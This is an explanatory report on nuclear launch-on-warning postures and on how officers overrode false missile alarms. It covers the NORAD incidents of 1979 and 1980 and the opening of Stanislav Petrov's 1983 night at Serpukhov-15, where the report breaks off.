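# Human override of nuclear false alarms under launch-on-warning postures

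## How a missile warning becomes a launch decision

Launch on warning is a nuclear posture in which a state is ready to fire its missiles on sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) often sit in underground silos whose positions the enemy knows, so an accurate first strike could destroy them. A state that fears such a strike has a reason to launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive. Its leaders must then act on reports from satellites, radars and computers when the attack, if there is one, is half an hour or less away.

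Warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening, as they did in the United States in November 1979, the Soviet Union in September 1983 and Russia in January 1995. None of these false alarms led to a launch. There is dispute over both how much human judgment contributed to this and the value of precommitment. Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to a response, which makes retaliation more certain by leaving less to human judgment at the time.

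### Three postures

The postures differ in what must happen before a launch. Launch on warning allows firing on a sensor report alone. Launch under attack means firing while an attack is arriving, though Soviet usage restricted the term to firing after the first warheads had exploded but before the attack was over. Delayed retaliation means absorbing the attack and then striking back with the surviving forces.

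Soviet planners called launch under attack *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* and delayed retaliation *otvetnyy udar*. These definitions come from handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), run by the arms-control scholar Pavel Podvig, published them. A third term, *vstrechnyy udar*, meant launch on warning, a strike launched before the enemy's warheads land. By Khromov's account, the Soviet Union never relied on such a strike. Writers often mistakenly use *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* to mean launch on warning, which makes Soviet practice look hastier than Khromov described.

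American terminology is ambiguous too. An option called "launch under attack" entered US war planning in the late 1970s. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, the nuclear command scholar Bruce Blair thought this option weakened older safeguards, including confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. In this report, "launch on warning" includes any option that does not wait for explosions, whatever the planners called it.

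Delayed retaliation gives leaders more time to decide, but they lose weapons in the attack. According to a Soviet document that Podvig cites, about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, still enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. Planners who believed that had little need to hurry. Launch under attack saves more of the force, but the missiles have to leave their silos amid nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union hardened its missiles for this purpose in the early 1980s. The measures included a black coating on the R-36M2 that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. According to Khromov, the hardening, especially of the electronics, cost about as much as the entire silo-hardening programme a decade earlier.

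Launch on warning saves the most missiles but leaves the least time to decide. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) defends it on the grounds that an enemy has less reason to attack if it cannot be sure of destroying American ICBMs before they launch. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls launch on warning the riskiest of the scenarios, because a provocation or a malfunction could set off a catastrophe. Both claims can be true, since the first is about deterring a real attack and the second is about launching when there is none.

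### One warning through the American system

In October 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater reported on their investigation of false alerts that June. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how a warning moved through the American system at the time, from the first sensor to the president.

If a Soviet crew launched an ICBM, an infrared satellite would detect the heat of its burning motor shortly afterwards, and the system would compare the signature with those of Soviet missiles it had observed before. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, so a detector sensitive enough to catch every launch will also report some that never happened. Making it insensitive enough to avoid these false alarms will cause it to miss real launches. The problem persisted after the Cold War. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM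 Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines an instruction that US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, issued in 2011. The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination (sorting threatening events from harmless ones) and notification. Operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports at each stage, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

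The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of large ground radars, should detect the ICBM several minutes after the satellite does. Another radar type, Pave Paws, scanned for missiles from submarines off the east and west coasts, and two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. The satellite detects heat, while radar detects echoes from solid objects, so sunlight or a fire that causes a false satellite warning should not also cause a false radar warning. The two-sensor rule, officially called "dual phenomenology", requires two sensors using different physical effects to agree before an attack is believed. The senators considered it a fundamental feature of the design.

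Four command posts received warning information. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command, was in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, was in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center was in the Pentagon, and its alternate was at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws radars sent data directly to all four. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on its findings. During a submarine attack, officers outside NORAD could therefore compare a display fed directly by the sensors with one from NORAD's computers, but they had only NORAD's reports of what the ICBM warning radars detected.

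Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the task of deciding whether the nation is under attack separate from the task of responding. They conceded that almost nobody had formally studied the question. But every officer and official they asked agreed, reasoning that the two tasks require different kinds of judgment and would both be done under extreme pressure.

### Three conference calls

An ambiguous signal started a telephone conference among the command posts. There were three kinds of conference, each involving more senior people than the last.

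The lowest-level conference was the missile display conference, in which the duty officers at the four posts looked at the data together. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat to North America. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine conferences, for events other than threatening or ambiguous launches, and another 78, about one every five days, to evaluate possible threats to the continent. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69.

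If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference followed. It drew in people above the duty officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, and it could order first steps to protect the forces. Hart and Goldwater counted four in 1979 and 1980:

- In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a spent rocket body, close to falling out of orbit, for a submarine missile.
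- In November 1979 simulated attack data got into NORAD's live system.
- In March 1980 Soviet submarine forces fired four missiles in training, and one of them produced an unusual projection of where it might land.
- In June 1980 a computer chip failed.

Only the March conference concerned missiles that existed.

The last was the missile attack conference, which brought in all senior personnel, including the president. As of October 1980, nobody had convened one. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction uses other names, "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences, for calls that the warning staff join.

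The conferences only advise. The American system exists to support the president's exclusive authority to order the use of nuclear weapons (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025).

### The minutes that remain

A Soviet ICBM took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile launched from a submarine near the coast took much less. According to the National Security Archive's history of the sensors, infrared satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes of warning, early-warning radars about 15 minutes, and only three to seven minutes were available from the 1960s radars for detecting submarine launches off the North American coast.

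A satellite warning leaves nearly the whole flight time for a response, but a commander who follows the two-sensor rule and waits for radar confirmation may have only half of it left. The conferences, the call to the president, the briefing, the order and its transmission to the missile crews must all fit into the remaining time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to the memoirs of his former aide Robert Gates.

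Submarines also made the problem worse because their missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts. The senators therefore assumed that the full system might work only between the first detection and the first impact. After that, the country would depend on whatever had got into the air in time. The pressure to decide early came from the vulnerability of the command system as well as that of the country's own missiles.

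Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate in some nuclear scenarios, but only minutes under launch on warning.

Soviet leaders had even less time to decide, because the Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward and its satellites did little to extend it. Their planners drew the opposite conclusion from this and rejected launch on warning after considering it around 1970, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. They split the decision into two steps instead. Once the General Staff had validated an alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call among the political and military leaders. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the minister of defence and the chief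 of the General Staff, though Podvig knows of no reliable information on exactly who had to take part. He is almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone. If those on the call agreed, they sent a "preliminary command" that made the forces physically able to carry out a launch order, which they could not do in peacetime. Because this command was not an order to fire, the leaders could issue it on weaker evidence. The General Staff then waited, and a launch order would follow only after nuclear detonations on Soviet territory. Even then the leaders could hold back, for instance if a single warhead looked like an accident.

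This account rests largely on interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories, and Podvig describes the record as fragmentary. He adds that the system technically allowed a true launch on warning, though this would have been extremely risky. The evidence is good on what the designers intended but weaker on what a frightened leadership might have done.

### Steps that can be taken back

A range of protective measures lies between an alarm and a launch, and it matters a great deal which of them are reversible. Those taken during the false alert of 3 June 1980 were. At about 2:26 in the morning, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the alert crews to their bombers to start the engines. When the display cleared,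 the crews shut the engines down and stayed in their aircraft.

A faulty circuit caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its lines by sending the other posts a constant stream of messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the circuit was turning some of the zeros into 2s at random. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

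Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start engines. Bombers on the ground have very few minutes to escape, and starting their engines does not commit anyone to an attack, which would require many more steps under senior civilian and military control. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, made the same distinction to President Carter. He wrote that more false alerts were to be expected, but that because people read the data there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Unlike a ballistic missile, a bomber can turn back after it has taken off.

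A protective step can go ahead even after the warning has been judged false. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference had already set its departure in motion. The other side may also see such steps without knowing the reason for them. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers watching an American alert might begin one of their own and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

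SAC changed its procedure afterwards. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's report with data coming directly from the sensors.

### Doubting the attack and refusing the response

The June display was a false alarm, meaning that the warning system reported an attack that was not happening. Human override means that a person decides to stop or discount what a warning system or standing procedure calls for. The term covers two quite different acts.

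In an override of fact, a person stops the response because she doubts that the attack is real. For example, a duty officer might see sixty missiles over the Arctic on her screen, but report the alarm as false because the radar that should be tracking them by now detects nothing. She does not object to the policy of retaliation, and would have passed the warning on if the radar had shown sixty tracks.

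Refusal means declining to carry out the response despite believing that the attack is real. For example, a missile officer may know that his capital has been destroyed and that his launch order is valid, but not turn his key because firing would kill millions and save no one.

Overriding a warning because it is judged false supports a launch-on-warning policy, since a government that intends to answer attacks does not want to answer imaginary ones. Refusing to launch even when the attack is believed to be real defeats the policy, and an enemy who expects refusal has less to fear. Someone who wants to make a nuclear threat more believable will therefore want to prevent refusals but still allow false warnings to be overridden. But both depend on the same person having the power to say no in the same few minutes. Outsiders also cannot always tell which has happened, because an officer who dreads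 the order has a strong motive to find the evidence weak.

### Where the United States, Russia and China stand

The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department set out in 2026 to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal Nuclear Posture Review, the last of which dates from 2022. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had praised the first Trump administration's declaratory policy to a Senate committee in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. In August, he and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said the policy on conditions for nuclear use would not change (Arms Control Association, 2026). This official position concerns which attacks might draw a nuclear response, but does not settle whether the United States would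 wait for an explosion before launching its missiles.

The clearest statements about American launch on warning come from outside government. In an essay on the 1983 alarm, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project says the American system works by launching as soon as the warning system detects an attack. The Heritage Foundation treats the ability to launch ICBMs promptly as part of deterrence. Neither statement shows that a president would use the option. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American officials have usually played it down in favour of retaliating after an attack, which allows more time to think. There is little doubt that the United States can launch on warning, but it is unclear how far its war plans rely on doing so.

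American planning also affects how quickly other countries feel they must act. US forces are required to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched, which is called "damage limitation". The Arms Control Association objects to this requirement because it gives Russia or China a reason to fire early if they believe an attack is coming. Colby reportedly wants the new review to give it less weight.

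**Russia.** Kristensen, Korda and colleagues report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that the first condition for nuclear use in the Kremlin's 2024 text is receiving "reliable data" on a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies. Podvig notes that this clause was already in the 2020 version. The 2024 text added a similar clause for a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and other craft that cross the Russian border.

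Outside analysts disagree about how Russia would act on a missile warning. Kristensen and colleagues judge that its silo and submarine missiles are ready to launch within minutes. They also report that only three men (the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff) are believed to hold the briefcases that can authorise a launch, and that one of the other two is believed to have to cosign the president's order. Podvig accepts that the published wording suggests Russia would launch on warning from sensor data alone, but he suspects the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing. He sees no change in the conditions that led Soviet designers to wait for explosions before a launch.

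The state of Russia's sensors gives his doubt some support. In December 2025, Podvig reported in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one early-warning satellite appeared to be working, though he later wrote that the satellites "may not be dead yet". Without satellites, Russia would lose the earliest part of its warning and have nothing to check its radars against.

The main evidence on China's posture is an outside assessment, the US Defense Department's annual report on China's military, published in December 2025. The department judged that in 2024 China "probably made progress" towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, "similar to launch on warning", as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the Pentagon's view that China had probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles "very likely intended"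 for that purpose. Erickson (2025) summarises the report's figures for speed as 90 seconds to detect an ICBM and three to four minutes to raise the alert. When asked about the silo claims, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman did not address the details and accused Washington of seeking a pretext to upgrade its own nuclear forces, according to The Edge Singapore.

Analysts disagree about what China's nuclear build-up means. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the arsenal at about 600 warheads, with more in production. In *Launch on warning*, Gorgoń (2026) thinks the count matters less than the sensors and the chain of command, which he reads as evidence of a shift in doctrine. In *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) draws on Chinese sources to dispute the common view in Washington that Beijing has given up minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping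 only as many weapons as retaliation requires. He argues that China's leaders have always shaped the force according to who they judged the main adversary to be. He and Gorgoń may disagree less than they seem to, because a state can keep a force meant purely for retaliation and still plan to fire it before the first warhead lands.

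## Checking a warning against other sensors: the NORAD alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the warning display at NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain, showed a mass Soviet missile attack on North America. The Soviet Union had launched nothing. Data from a test scenario had entered the live system, which processed them as a real warning and sent them automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

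The fullest official account is a memo from Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, to President Carter. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it to Brzezinski on 21 November in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was spurious and so began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. Meanwhile, the deputy director for operations at the Pentagon's command center convened a threat assessment conference, one step below the conference that brings in the president. In under a minute, officers at the Pentagon and SAC had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's own staff found inconsistencies at about the same time. The conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

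By then, according to the National Security Archive, NORAD had alerted its interceptor force and launched ten fighters. The president's airborne command post, from which he could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off from Andrews Air Force Base without him or Brown. Brown listed both launches among the things that needed correcting and told Carter that officials were revising the procedures behind them.

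Other sources give slightly different times. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD declared that no attack was under way. The National Security Archive also gave eight minutes in 2020, and put the number of missiles displayed at 1,400. Its headline has NORAD concluding that an "Attack Was Underway", presumably a mistake for the opposite. The times may differ because Brown timed the conference's evaluation and the other sources timed NORAD's formal statement.

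### Silent sensors that were working

According to Brown's memo, the staff compared the display with satellite and radar data. The display showed missile launches, but the infrared satellites that should have detected the exhaust reported none, and both the satellites and their data links were operating normally. The display also showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that watched for them were working and had detected nothing.

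The fact that the sensors showed no tracks was evidence of a false alarm only because they were working. A broken radar also detects nothing, so an officer who sees no tracks has to know that the radar is running and get its data by a path that avoids whatever has failed. SAC and the Pentagon had such a path in their direct lines from the satellites and the submarine-warning radars, and Brown gave these lines much of the credit for how quickly officers there became suspicious.

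The display was less help. David Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had all the features of an attack meant to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Test data of this kind have to resemble a real attack to be useful, so someone who studied only the display, however carefully, might well have found it convincing.

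Accounts conflict on whether American nuclear forces moved. Wright writes that missile crews went to a higher alert and bomber crews ran to their planes, and Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that the bomber and missile forces were on "full alert". Brown told Carter in a top-secret memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in sounding calm, but dozens of officers had witnessed the events, so a false statement would have been easy to expose. Bomber crews did run to their planes in June 1980, and later writers may have mistakenly included that detail in accounts of the November alarm.

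### Why "wrong tape" is too simple

NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack appeared on the regular warning display for reasons that investigators never fully established. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Wright repeats this version, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

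NORAD's review board spent four months trying to find the cause of the false alarm. NORAD's commander, Lieutenant General James Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that the board had run a final test on 14 February and still could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

Even if the alarm began with one person loading the wrong tape, NORAD as an institution had chosen to run tests on the computers it also used to detect a real attack. Its staff had seen the danger. They told Senator Gary Hart in December 1979 that they had asked for a separate computer for testing, but that the request had failed for lack of funds. The money came after the alarm, and *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, puts the cost of the new off-site test facility at $16 million. The GAO found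 that the 427M programme had suffered for years from divided management and from an order to use standard military computers that were inadequate for the work. However, it blamed the alarms on faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages, not on how the Air Force bought computers.

Brown assured Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. This addressed one way false data could reach the display. Brown conceded that the 427M system still had bugs.

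### Brezhnev's protest

On 13 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered an oral message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Cyrus Vance (1979), the secretary of state, passed the text to Carter the same day. Brezhnev was willing to accept that the alarm had been an error, but said that such errors had to be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He had read that neither the president nor the secretary of defense had been told, and he warned that the world could find itself on the brink of a precipice without American leaders knowing. He added that although the Americans were blaming a computer, people had made the decisions in the end.

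Brown had taken the same facts as good news because the conference had settled the matter so fast that the president did not need to be involved. To the Soviet government, it looked as if American forces could start to move because of a computer error without the country's leaders knowing. Both readings are reasonable. Correcting an error at a low level spares the president a frightening call, but a foreign government watching fighters take off cannot know that duty officers are already dealing with the error.

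Washington's response was mostly defensive. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram to the American mission at NATO, told diplomats to emphasise that the system allowed human judgment to override malfunctions. It was sent two weeks before NATO ministers were to decide on new nuclear missiles in Europe, and it warned that Moscow might use the alarm to sway them. It also said that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who later investigated the episode, found that there had been none. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom likewise dismissed the Soviet message as "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign".

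Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed. In a State Department memo of 16 November 1979, he wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him. He asked whether Washington would not also be concerned if a Soviet false alert had sent up a dozen planes. The reply sent to the Soviet embassy on 4 December still called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

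### The call to Brzezinski

In his memo, Brown offered reassurance about both the people and the machines, praising "a system design that places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Brzezinski told Carter in a covering note that Brown considered the system vindicated.

Robert Gates, who had worked for Brzezinski and later became secretary of defense, gives a much more alarming account in his memoirs, which the National Security Archive quotes. He heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have only minutes to order retaliation, so he said he would wait for a second call confirming the launch and the targets before he called Carter. He also told Odom to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. In the second call, Odom raised the number of missiles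 to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates adds that somebody had put exercise tapes into the computer.

This is hard to reconcile with the alarm Brown described. Three calls, with waits between them, would have had to happen within six or eight minutes, while officers at SAC and the Pentagon already doubted the warning. Brown's memo does not mention a call to the White House. It is also odd that Brzezinski sent Carter a note about a vindicated system twelve days after the same system had brought him within a minute of recommending nuclear war.

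In 2020 the National Security Archive suggested that the story combines two alarms, those of November 1979 and 3 June 1980. The June alarm came at night and lasted about half an hour. The number of missiles reported rose from 2 to 200 and then to 2,020, close to the progression Gates remembered. SAC crews were sitting in their bombers, and Odom, who was listening to the Pentagon's conference call that night, described it as "eerie". The exercise tape is the only detail that clearly comes from November. Daryl Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates the call in the story to June 1980, while a nearly identical text on Global Issues dates it to November 1979.

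Odom did get calls at night. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put him on a conference about a missile a radar had reported off the coast of Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the White House switchboard alerted him at the lowest level of warning, two or three times a year, and could have connected Brzezinski and the president instantly. A call to Brzezinski could therefore have bypassed the escalating conferences Brown described, which may be why official accounts omit it.

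June 1980 is the more likely date, but the evidence does not settle it. The story matters on either date because it shows what happens to a warning after it leaves the command posts. Checking other sensors ended this alarm too, since Odom's last message was that they had detected nothing, but Brzezinski was the last to find out. The officers at the screens had doubts within minutes, while Brzezinski, who would advise the president, knew only that the number of reported missiles was rising.

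### The same check in June 1980

The faulty NORAD circuit behind the alarm of 3 June 1980 caused three incidents in all. Brown described them to Carter in a memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time the alternate command center at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. The screens cleared before anyone acted, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

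The false warnings in the second incident, on 3 June, became implausible as it went on. Six minutes after the first false submarine missiles appeared, SAC's screen showed 2,020 ICBMs. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and then 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly hit their targets already. The Pentagon's duty officers had good reason to doubt this, because they were in a likely target and it had not been hit.

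NORAD's own screen showed none of the false data because its data came by another route. NORAD could therefore truthfully tell SAC that no sensor had detected a launch, but it could not see what its own equipment was sending out. According to a NORAD chronology written in July, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), the Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference fourteen minutes after the alarm began. He raised it to a threat assessment conference ten minutes later, although NORAD had by then called the data false. Hart and Goldwater explain that he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as a result of this conference.

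Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and it recurred despite a software fix meant to catch it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. SAC's crews ran to their aircraft again and started the engines, although SAC knew what the system had done on 3 June. Odom's White House memo that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), notes that this time officers did not escalate the matter to a threat assessment conference. According to Budura's chronology, the display conference ended four minutes after the false numbers appeared. SAC ended its alert thirteen minutes later.

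Officers made the comparison correctly each time. What they could not do was keep the bomber crews in their barracks, because SAC's alert did not wait for the comparison. The changes that followed addressed this and several weaknesses in the equipment:

- SAC would no longer raise its alert until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning, or until data arrived directly from the satellites or the Pave Paws radars.
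- The command posts kept a voice line permanently open so that they could quickly identify a false display.
- NORAD installed a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever a message reported attacking missiles.
- The messages that tested the lines no longer had the form of an attack report with zeros in it.

According to the GAO, NORAD's commander also had to release every outgoing warning message.

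In November, Brown had called the system "fundamentally sound". He now told Carter that the new incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He still trusted the people and ordered measures to reinforce what he called the human safeguards, but he worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. Improving the cross-check cannot entirely remove that problem, because every false alarm that officers correctly dismiss gives them a reason to dismiss the next.

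### Whether the system worked

Hart and Goldwater, who gave the strongest public defence, concluded that the June incidents had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. The electronics had produced false information, but trained people had judged it correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction, so "in a real sense the total system worked properly". They also said that false alerts would happen again and that the country would have to rely on the collective judgment of the people who ran the system. In testimony in 1985, however, the GAO said that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

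Sagan rejects the comforting verdict in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argues, in the National Security Archive's summary, that the outcome depended on circumstances nobody at NORAD controlled. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if there had been a political crisis, more nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse. He treats the alarms as "normal accidents", which complex systems can be expected to produce, and as symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, which officials avoid looking for when they blame a 46-cent chip or a man with the wrong tape.

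The coincidence that Sagan imagines is plausible. In March 1980, Soviet submarine forces fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, wrote that launches there were not unusual, but that the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the test data of November 1979 had entered the display on the night of those launches, the officers at SAC and the Pentagon would have checked their satellites for reassurance and found real launches. They might still have worked out that four missiles were not a mass raid, but it would have taken them longer and they would have been less sure.

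Bruce Blair's objection that the launch-under-attack option weakened older safeguards concerns the time available to check a warning. The Archive connects it with the argument that Minuteman ICBMs should be taken off high alert because a false warning is more dangerous when missiles can be launched almost immediately. In November 1979, officers began to doubt the warning after about a minute but needed nearly six to conclude that there was no attack. If aides had woken the president in the third minute, he would have heard that some of the data looked wrong. He might have had to decide whether to launch before anyone could tell him that there was no attack.

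Odom came to a similar view from inside the White House. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written after the June alarms, he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, arguing that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the problems alone. He compared American war plans with those of Germany and Russia in 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces that could survive a very large attack and respond when the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

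Hart and Goldwater's defence is sound as an account of what happened. There is no good evidence that anybody in the conferences came close to recommending a launch, and the one official who reportedly did was outside them. The defence is much weaker as a prediction, because each time the sensors were working and had nothing to detect, and there was no crisis under way. The senators themselves had noticed "an air of confusion" on 3 June after the officers decided that the data were false, and they wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. They also asked whether any checklist could cover every case, and whether controllers were trained to strike the right balance between following a checklist and using their judgment.

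The alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended in overrides of fact, meaning that officers judged the warnings false. Nobody had to decide whether to retaliate, and nobody refused an order. The outcome did not rest on one person's courage or insight, because engineers had provided separate sensors and lines, procedures required officers at several posts to compare what they saw, and a conference let them pool the results. An officer who doubted the display could point to a radar that had detected nothing, and colleagues hundreds of miles away could confirm it. The human judgment that Brown praised consisted mostly of competently carrying out a check that others had designed in advance.

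Checking a warning against other sensors still required someone to decide how much disagreement was enough to discount it. In the October 1979 alarm, one of three West Coast radars indicated with high confidence that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wrote that, technically, the duty officer at the Pentagon should have started a higher-level conference and brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered doing so but held off because no second radar had picked up the missile, and the predicted time of impact passed.

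## Doubting a warning on one's own judgment: Stanislav Petrov in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a command centre south-west of Moscow reported that the United States had launched an ICBM at the Soviet Union, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right, and he became known as the man who saved the world after the story came out in the 1990s.

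In 1979, American officers could check a false display against working satellites and radars. Petrov's false report came from the satellites themselves, and the radars could not yet have detected a missile from Montana. He had to decide with less evidence and largely on his own. It is less clear whether a war depended on his decision, and Podvig thinks it did not.

### How sunlight passed for missiles

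The warning came from Oko ("eye"), a satellite system that went on combat duty in 1982. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across and an infrared sensor to detect the heat of a burning missile motor. The sensor could pick out a motor against space but not against the Earth. The satellites therefore flew elongated orbits from which they saw the American missile fields at the edge of the planet, where a rising missile would soon have only space behind it. Smaller telescopes gave the operators a wide view in visible and infrared light. The satellites sent their images in real time to Serpukhov-15, the station where Petrov worked.

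*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains another advantage of looking along the edge of the Earth. Sunlight reflected from clouds had to cross a great deal of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of it. This protection failed on the night of the alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay directly between it and the sun. Such an alignment can happen near the autumn equinox. Any high clouds over Malmstrom would have had little air above them to absorb the light, and at that angle they would have reflected it like mirrors instead of scattering it. The computer counted the reflections from successive clouds as separate launches.

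Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it fits later events. According to Podvig, a military commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite over the eastern Atlantic, which viewed the missile fields from a second angle and would not have the same glare at the same time.

### The night at Serpukhov-15

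Petrov ran the shift that watched the satellite data and had no authority over any weapon. His job was to check a warning and report his assessment to the headquarters of the early-warning army. From there a warning went to the Air Defence Forces and then to the General Staff, which would consult Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was ill. He was an engineer by background and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

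The fullest account of the night is in *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) retells it. A few quiet hours into Petrov's 12-hour shift, a siren went off and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. The computer rated the report as highly reliable. The system soon reported more launches, the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK", and Petrov's staff began to panic. He later told the BBC that the alarm was "loud enough to raise a dead man from his grave" (quoted by RFE/RL).

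The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They also looked at the satellite picture, which did not confirm a launch. According to Podvig, Petrov then reported to the early-warning army's command centre that he judged the alarm to be false. Meanwhile, General Staff officers seem to have been calling him for more information.

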